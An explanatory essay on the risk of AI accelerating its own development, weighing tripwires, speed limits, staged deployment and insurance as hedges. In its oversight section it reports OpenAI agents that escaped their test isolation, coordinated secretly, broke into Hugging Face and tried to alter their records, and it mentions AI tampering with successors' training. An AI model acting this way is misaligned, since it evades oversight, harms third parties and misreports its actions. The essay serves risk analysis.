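# Hedging against runaway growth in AI capability: tripwires, speed limits, staged deployment and insurance

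## What self-reinforcing AI progress is, and what it means to hedge against it

AI companies now use their own AI systems for much of the work of developing the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and sometimes suggest which experiments to run. Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, according to its *When AI builds itself* (2026). Using AI systems to build better AI systems, which then build better ones, is called recursive self-improvement. It comes in degrees, up to "full" self-improvement, in which people have no part. If each round of improvement made the next one arrive sooner, years of progress might happen in months or less, an acceleration known as an intelligence explosion. None has happened, and experts disagree about whether one will. Hedging against an intelligence explosion means accepting the drawbacks of precautions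 now, knowing that the precautions may turn out to have been unnecessary.

The term "recursive self-improvement" has caused some confusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use it for any feedback in which AI systems' abilities help to build better AI systems. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without people. The broad sense is more useful for designing precautions, which have to be in place before the extreme cases arrive.

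The idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes the passage and makes explicit that the design step can repeat. On 28 July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability, without stopping development for good. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. They argued that society may need more time, that competition keeps any one company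 or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints their reasoning in full. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August. Shortly before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

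### The feedback loop

Suppose a company employs two thousand researchers and trains a model that can do some of their work. It can run many thousands of copies of the model at once, so its effective research workforce is suddenly much larger than its human staff. The larger workforce is faster at finding improvements, such as cheaper training methods, better data and cleaner code. Those improvements go into the next model, which does more kinds of research work or does the same work with less computing power. The same chips can then run a more skilled or larger workforce, which starts work on the model after that. This cycle can repeat without the company hiring anyone or buying any hardware.

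Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's, which may be optimistic.

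Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This suggests that millions of extra researchers would speed up progress rather than mostly get in each other's way, but it isn't conclusive, since losing nine researchers in ten may hurt more than a tenfold increase helps. They also grant that earlier technologies contributed to their own improvement. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. AI may differ in the share of the work that the technology itself takes over, which could grow until people contribute very little.

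The loop can run through software or hardware, at very different speeds. Software here includes algorithms, training data, code and the organisation of research, and a company can use a software improvement in further research almost at once. Using a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. According to Ord, designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, developing a better way of pretraining a model takes months, and producing a new "scaffold", the ordinary program that wraps around a model and gives it tasks, takes seconds. Most of the worry is therefore about an explosion driven by software gains alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

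### Returns to research effort

Faster research does not guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers make the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. The returns to research effort, written r, measure whether research labour grows fast enough to outweigh this increasing difficulty. If doubling the total research ever done on AI software doubles the software's quality, r is 1. If quality quadruples, r is 2, and if it rises by only about 40%, r is one half.

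Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software doubles the workforce. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of software quality takes as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to make up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes longer. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time. Physical limits on computation mean that r cannot stay above 1 forever, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

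The model behind this comes from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $A$ is software quality and $E$ is research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises over time only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning that r, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, is above 1.

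Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research, using counts of published papers as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are very wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only range that lies wholly above 1.

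Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. From these values, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. These projections hold only if r keeps its value and nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

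The figure of a year and a half depends on $\lambda$ as well as r. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is odd, since researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, and both Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, hold $\lambda$ at 1 or below. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out whatever jump would come when millions of automated researchers first joined a few thousand human ones.

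### The frictions

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, but those returns are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that paper counts miss work that spills over from neighbouring fields (language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that owes much to computer vision), and that their output data consist of little more than an average growth rate. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years in which computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to better software may be due to bigger machines, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and counting those would make r higher. The newest estimate, Tadepalli's from October 2026, concerns the efficiency with which AI systems run, which bears most directly on the size of an automated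 workforce. It puts r at 1.07, very close to the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Computing power, or compute, is a separate obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill tried a version of their model in which compute carries about two thirds of the weight in research and its supply stays fixed. This cuts all their estimates of r to a third of their original values, which puts every one below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace compute. Its two versions of the model give different answers, depending on how large a useful experiment must be. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion cannot happen if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training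 runs, but it might if small experiments are enough to predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, but nobody has shown how far they can do so reliably.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new text will not appear on the internet fast enough to sustain even the present pace of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers have got around this in mathematics and coding by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an AI system can make a change, run a test and see the result, but it suits biology much less. A shortage of data might therefore make an explosion uneven across fields without preventing it.

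Tasks that resist automation can also limit self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic reports that choosing which problems matter and which results to trust is still a human strength. If such a task is indispensable, speeding up the other tasks leaves many AI systems waiting for a few people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

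Tadepalli breaks "fast enough" into two conditions: AI systems must keep taking over new research tasks (capability), and they must keep needing less compute for the tasks they already do (efficiency). Neither makes up for the other, because efficiency without capability ends in the queue just described, while capability without efficiency spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without adding any workers. On recent trends, capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is so close to the threshold that it could fall on either side. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop the process even where both conditions hold.

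The last friction is training time, since a large training run can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take five weeks, less than half the length of such a run. Either each new model would have to improve enormously on the last, or companies would have to avoid retraining from scratch. They might improve one model repeatedly after its main training, or reach a given capability with less training. There is no direct evidence of how far these workarounds can go.

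Compute looks like the most serious of these obstacles, because one plausible but unproven assumption about it brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold. METR's researchers reviewed a similar list and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the obstacles, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A back-of-the-envelope calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

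### Explosions that fizzle or level off

Ord asks what shape an explosion would take. Let the rate of improvement be proportional to present capability raised to some power. If the power is one half, capability grows with the square of time, so it keeps rising but falls ever further behind an exponential. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. (Ord calls this power r as well, but it is a different quantity from the ratio above. In the earlier notation it is $1 + \lambda - \beta$, and it passes 1 at the same point as the ratio does.)

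Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. The important question is what limits it first, and Ord's main candidate is the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once around the loop. In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, automated researchers do the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings have happened after four years. This works only because the loop gets shorter without limit. If each loop takes at least some minimum time, even a minute, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how large each improvement is.

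Ord thinks there is probably some floor on how short the loop can get. Progress would then start at its human pace, speed up as automation shortened the loop, settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and level off as capability approached a ceiling. The ceiling might be low. An AI agent that only redesigns its own scaffold would probably improve a little and then stall, because its underlying model never changes. Larger loops could stall at the limits of training data, silicon chips or neural networks.

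The case for precaution does not depend on r being above 1. If automation made everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord counts as enough to introduce many of the dangers.

### What speed adds to the risks, and to the benefits

AI could do harm at any pace. Chan and colleagues name three ways in which an explosion would make things worse.

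Defences could fall behind. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Human decisions do not speed up either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only a day to decide they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

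Human oversight could also weaken. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the skill to fix them, and an AI system with aims of its own could tamper with the training of its successors. The Hugging Face incident is a small, early example of this kind of risk. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on security tests, each supposedly in isolation. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

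Finally, power could become concentrated. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink everybody else. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy think tank, also worries about companies, because the models a developer uses internally could pull far ahead of anything available to the public.

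These dangers are uncertain even if an explosion happens. In computer security, attack and defence might both operate at machine speed. AI systems could become superhuman in mathematics long before they are superhuman at everything, and they could do safety research too. The lag in defences is the least speculative of the three mechanisms, because it requires only that some processes speed up while others cannot, and could happen without a hostile AI or a power grab.

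The benefits would come sooner as well. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing arriving years or decades early, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add longer healthy lives and material abundance. People who would have died waiting for a treatment would live. Any measure that slows AI progress would delay some of these benefits, and the delay would harm people whether or not an explosion was coming.

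### Hedging

A hedge is a sacrifice made now to reduce the chance or size of a loss in a scenario that may never happen. Households hedge against fire by fitting smoke alarms, hanging heavy doors that hold back flames for half an hour, keeping petrol in the shed instead of the kitchen, and paying for insurance every year. Most never have a fire, but that does not make the precautions a mistake. The comparison fails in one respect because insurers have long records of how often houses burn, while nobody has any record of intelligence explosions.

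The measures against runaway AI progress do the same four jobs as the household's. Some give warning, as the smoke alarm does. These are regular figures on how much AI research is automated and how fast it is progressing, incident reports, and tripwires. A tripwire is a measurable condition that triggers a set response, with both decided in advance.

Speed limits give people more time to respond to advances in AI. A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a developer may use to improve capabilities, and a waiting period sets a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to develop a more capable one. Pacing agreements between companies or countries are also speed limits. IFP proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, when a company crosses one, steering its chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading the use of existing AI.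 Progress under such a scheme might still be much faster than it is today.

Some hedges limit exposure, so that runaway growth does less damage if it happens. Under staged deployment, a model's users and permitted uses expand in steps, with a test to pass at each step. Running automated research on networks with no outside connection also limits exposure, as do better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would be worth having even if AI progress stalled.

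Insurance, legal liability and reserve funds cover losses after the fact. They can also discourage carelessness beforehand, if careless developers have to pay higher premiums. But compensation works only if insurers, courts and claimants are still largely able to function after the event. It is therefore a reasonable remedy for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but would be of little use after a permanent loss of control over AI.

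## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about an intelligence explosion without knowing how likely it is, since waiting for certainty is also a decision. Economists and policy writers have proposed several rules for acting when the probability is disputed. Nearly all of these rules favour some preparation, but they differ on whether to slow AI development now, before there is clear evidence of danger.

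### Expected value, with a worked example

The most familiar rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion and a 10% chance that an explosion ends badly. The chance of a bad outcome is then 2%. If that outcome would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20 units.

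One precaution is a standing brake, a limit on AI development that applies from today. It costs 8 whether or not the bad outcome occurs, and halves the loss if it does. Halving the loss saves 10 on average, so the net gain is 2.

The alternative is readiness. The decision-maker pays 1 to prepare the same brake, with the staff, legal powers and measurements it needs, but applies it only after a warning. Applying it still costs 8 and still halves the loss. Suppose that a warning comes before 70% of bad cases, and that a false alarm goes off in 10% of harmless ones. The sum then has three parts:

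- A bad case with a warning has a 1.4% chance (70% of 2%). The brake saves 500 when that happens, which is worth 7.0 on average.
- The brake comes on in those 1.4% of cases and in another 9.8% that are false alarms (10% of 98%). At 8 each time, this costs about 0.9 on average.
- Preparation costs 1.

The net gain is about 5.1, more than twice that of the standing brake. If warnings come before only 30% of bad cases, the saving falls to 3.0 and the net gain to about 1.2. For any warning rate $w$, the net gain is

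$$10w - 8(0.02w + 0.098) - 1 = 9.84w - 1.784.$$

Readiness beats the standing brake only if $w$ is above about 38%. Below about 18%, it is worse than doing nothing.

In this example, a missed warning costs 492 (the 500 that the brake would have saved, minus the cost of braking), while a false alarm costs only 8. With a warning rate of 70%, readiness does better than the standing brake until false alarms occur in almost half of all harmless cases. But the example favors readiness by assuming that a late brake works as well as an early one. If braking after a warning removed only a quarter of the loss, the net gain from readiness would be 1.6, and the standing brake would do better.

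The ranking also depends on the assumed 2% chance of the bad outcome. The standing brake is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1.6%. Readiness, with a warning rate of 70%, is worthwhile from about 0.5% and better than the standing brake up to about 4%. So people who put the chance at 1% and at 3% should both choose readiness and don't need to resolve their disagreement first, while someone who puts it at 10% should want the brake on now.

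### The value of waiting

At a warning rate of 70%, readiness beats the standing brake by 3.1. Most of that advantage comes from avoiding the losses from a brake that turns out to be unnecessary. This is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth undeveloped. Suppose a dam would be worth 12, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 4 or 18. The valley is worth 11 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the dam. But if a survey next year will reveal the valley's value, the planner can wait, then build if the valley is worth 4 and keep it if it is worth 18. Waiting is worth 15 on average,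 minus the value lost by going a year without the dam. Claude Henry independently reached the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

With AI, both mistakes can be hard to undo. A developer cannot take back a model that others have copied, and a loss of control may be irreversible. Rules are also hard to withdraw. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their examples include a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to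 train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

These cases are a reason to delay detailed rules, but not to delay preparing. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. The option-value argument therefore supports building the capacity to slow or stop AI development now and deciding later whether to use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from greater worry about AI and reaches the same conclusion, which he calls "building the brakes".

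All this assumes that useful information arrives while there is still time to act on it. The assumption would fail if the first clear evidence were the explosion itself, or if the brake took longer to apply than the explosion lasted. If no usable warning is coming, waiting has no option value, and the case for a standing brake becomes much stronger.

### When the worst cases dominate

The analysis so far has assumed that the loss is a single known number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst case is.

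For many quantities, such as height, extreme values are so rare that they barely affect the average. Other quantities, such as deaths in wars, have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are rare but still common enough to matter. If the chance of exceeding a loss falls only tenfold each time the loss grows tenfold, then losses between 1,000 and 10,000 add as much to the expected loss as losses between 10,000 and 100,000. Every higher tenfold range adds the same amount again, so the expected loss has no limit.

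Weitzman argued that climate change has fat tails. Data on extreme warming are scarce, so scientists are unsure how widely outcomes could vary, and averaging over that uncertainty raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. If people's welfare also falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite and society should give up almost anything to reduce it. Data on intelligence explosions are even scarcer, so his argument seems to apply to them too.

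Other economists objected to the infinity. William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), showed that it depends on special assumptions, especially that welfare can fall without limit. Someone with such preferences would sacrifice nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, which nobody does. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), found that if losses are limited, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

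Even with a floor, the tail can dominate the expected loss. Adding a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100,000 to the worked example would raise the expected loss from 20 to 120. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the probability and size of that extreme loss, neither of which anyone can estimate. Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to ignore extreme outcomes, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on precautions or which ones to choose.

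The strictest form of the precautionary principle avoids the arithmetic by forbidding any activity that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject that version because regulation can also do harm. The European Union has a milder version that weighs the costs of acting against the costs of not acting, which again depends on the disputed probability. A third version reserves precaution for catastrophic harm, on the grounds that even a very small chance of extinction outweighs a large but finite benefit.

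Winter and Bullock accept the logic of this third version but doubt that it settles anything about AI. Restraint in democracies might not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states carried on. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case slowing it carries a catastrophic risk too. The second objection is stronger because it means that either choice could lead to catastrophe. The two risks are not necessarily equal, though, because restraint usually delays a benefit, whereas extinction removes it for good. The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous the years of delay would be.

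### Measures that are cheap to regret

Another approach is to look for measures that nobody would much regret if the danger never came. IFP proposes five criteria for near-term policy on automated AI research. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be unlikely;
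- avoid systematically putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

None of the criteria depends on how likely an explosion is, so people who disagree widely about the odds can apply them together. For example, IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. Even if no explosion happens, CAISI can still test models for use in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of IFP's other proposals are harder to call cheap. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment cost the sellers business whether or not the danger is real.

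IFP also points out that even an unprepared government would face public demands for action after a serious incident, and politicians might respond with something crude, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That would slow AI research, but it would also block computing power that people could use to solve other problems. The choice may therefore be between a planned slowdown and an improvised one, which makes readiness more valuable than the worked example suggests.

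Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach "radical optionality". It assumes that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that its abilities, its risks and the best way to handle it are deeply uncertain, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate well later. This would involve reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection, and rules that take effect only under specified conditions.

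Winter and Bullock argue that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, the remaining 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or about $1.7 trillion for CAISI's $84 million. Breaking even requires only 20 times the cost, or about $1.7 billion. But the argument applies equally to any measure with a 5% chance of helping, so it can't show which measures to prioritize. Governments will have to prioritize because they will run short of specialists and political attention long before they run out of money. Winter and Bullock also say little about when to stop preparing and start regulating, except that it is when dire risks are becoming apparent.

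Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* starts from uncertainty about how much automated research will speed up AI progress. Its most cautious forecast is noticeably better models every month or two, instead of every three or four, and its boldest is superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. The essay opposes detailed safety standards for now, because officials would probably write bad ones that made practices worse. It supports having independent experts check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises, and notes that auditors' fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

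Low-regret choice is seriously limited because it rules out any option with a substantial loss in the harmless case, however likely disaster is. At a 10% chance of disaster, the standing brake in the worked example is worth 42 and readiness about 33, but a strict low-regret test would still choose readiness. The rules compare as follows in that example.

| Rule | Standing brake now | Readiness | What could change the answer |
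|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Worth it, narrowly | Better, if the warning rate is above 38% | The probability of disaster |
| Option value | Wait | Yes | No usable warning |
| Fat tails | Yes, and a much stronger brake too | Yes, but too little alone | A limit on the worst loss, or equally extreme benefits |
| Precaution against catastrophe | Yes, if the loss is catastrophic | Too little alone | Catastrophic risks from delay |
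| Low regret | No | Yes | Side benefits that cover the brake's cost |

### What is known about the odds

Since the rules lead to different conclusions about the standing brake, the probability of runaway growth still matters. The evidence on it is mostly opinion, along with a record of how accurate earlier opinions have been.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11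 had such doubts and still named automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers' most common worries were that automation would amplify every other AI risk, and that people and institutions would fail to keep up.

The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, ten of whom they had found through personal connections and recommendations. The "20 of 25" figure is therefore some evidence of how concerned researchers reason, but it is not a probability or a measure of the field's opinion.

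The interviews also showed that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Each side can plausibly explain why the other might be wrong. Company researchers have watched several confident objections fail, but their companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, but work in a culture that rewards criticism. One interviewee said that a researcher who raised such scenarios might look like "a bit of a crackpot".

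Company leaders' forecasts have been more accurate, at least on the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitics, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

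Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, whose forecast was bolder than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than a thousand published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

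Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes full automation of coding leading to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

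This record is a reason to expect capabilities sooner than the typical expert does. It is much weaker evidence about runaway growth, because the forecasts concerned test scores and revenue. Progress can be faster than expected because companies spend more on chips, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is a strong claim that needs strong support, which its best-known defenders have not supplied. He points to bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If this is right, it should lower anyone's estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion. But precaution can be justified even if an explosion is unlikely, as in the worked example, where a 2% chance of disaster was enough.

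Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that such probabilities are subjective guesses, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory from which to derive them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and recommend making society more resilient. They warn that drastic limits on who may develop AI could reduce resilience by concentrating the technology in few hands. Their objection is a strong argument against precise calculations of expected value, and against any standing limit on the pace of AI development that rests on one, but a much weaker argument against preparation, which is useful over a wide range of probabilities.

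El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies on the fact that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the 60 years since Good's argument. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, on the standard model, acceleration takes hold only once AI systems do nearly all of the research. People who expect an explosion would therefore not have expected one by 2025. El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, shrank while research spending rose almost fivefold, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%.

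None of this establishes the odds of disaster, but it does affect how confident someone must be to hold each position. On the example's figures, rejecting even readiness requires putting the chance of disaster below about 0.5% or thinking warnings very unlikely. The sceptics have given good reasons to doubt an explosion, but hardly enough to justify that much confidence. Insisting on a standing brake requires either odds of disaster above about 4% or pessimism about warnings, and the evidence does not establish those either.

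### Whether too little restraint is worse than too much

Some people think under-regulating AI would be so much worse than over-regulating it that the exact odds of each error hardly matter. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" by comparison. Grace also thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last extremely long, and that fear of a permanent halt is a poor reason to refuse one when the danger is urgent.

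The errors in the worked example are unequal too. Leaving the brake off loses an extra 492 if the bad outcome happens, and putting it on loses 8 needlessly if it does not. But the harmless case is 49 times as likely, so the expected losses from the two errors are close, at about 10 and 8. Grace's argument therefore requires either a higher probability of disaster or a much larger loss. Anyone who counts extinction as the loss will think it is easily large enough.

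Carlsmith's essay names three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risks, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. A single company can practise restraint by using up its lead over competitors to do safety work, or by dropping out of the race. Collective restraint needs regulation or agreements. Carlsmith prefers a series of checks to one long pause. Developers would stop at each new level of capability, do safety research using existing AI systems, and move on once they had met a standard. A restraint regime therefore needs a way to let development resume as well as a way to stop it.

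Carlsmith also estimates how much a year of delay must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI might be roughly 0.1% a year. On the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would remove both risks, the reduction must be somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that, though perhaps not decades. The conclusion depends on how fast the danger is falling, so it does not support waiting for proof of safety. It also assumes that restraint works perfectly, starts and stops at the right times and has no side effects.

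Real restraint might last too long. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to the case for pausing, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum, and that a pause would frighten investors and make progress hard to restart. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But the essay also says that computing power would keep improving after investors left, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent end.

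Nuclear power is better evidence for this worry. According to Winter and Bullock, heavy regulation kept it too expensive to compete, and hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that it could have prevented. Society did not quickly return to this useful technology, which counts against Grace's confidence. The loss of life was terrible, though far smaller than extinction, and later generations can still build the reactors.

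Carlsmith doubts that restraint on AI could be permanent, because some projects would probably evade it. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A pause would slow these efficiency gains, but automated research could speed them up. Carlsmith therefore expects that never building superintelligence won't be an option in practice.

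To make restraint last longer, governments would have to police research as well as chips, since new algorithms can be developed without conspicuous factories. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary", and worries even more about putting all AI development into one project or giving one country the military dominance to enforce the rules. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. The danger of abuse grows as controls become more effective, and a regime tight enough to hold for decades would be a serious danger in itself. A leaky regime is unlikely to become permanent, but it may not prevent the disaster.

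Grace's asymmetry is most convincing for modest brakes, such as a domestic regulator that can stop a training run but does not own or control any AI. Aviation regulators have had that kind of power over aircraft for decades without building any. The asymmetry is much less convincing for a worldwide regime with no plan for ending. Carlsmith suggests protections against abuse, including independent bodies that share the oversight, requirements to publish what they do, and sunset clauses, under which powers lapse unless renewed. However, a sunset clause could cause a brake to lapse just when it was needed.

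## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

In the worked example, preparing a brake is better than applying one today only if usable warnings precede more than about 38% of bad cases. Whether that is realistic depends on what people can measure. There is plenty of evidence that AI systems are doing more of the work of AI research, less evidence that this is speeding research up, and very little on whether the pace will keep rising. Six quantities are worth watching.

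| Quantity | What a rise would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
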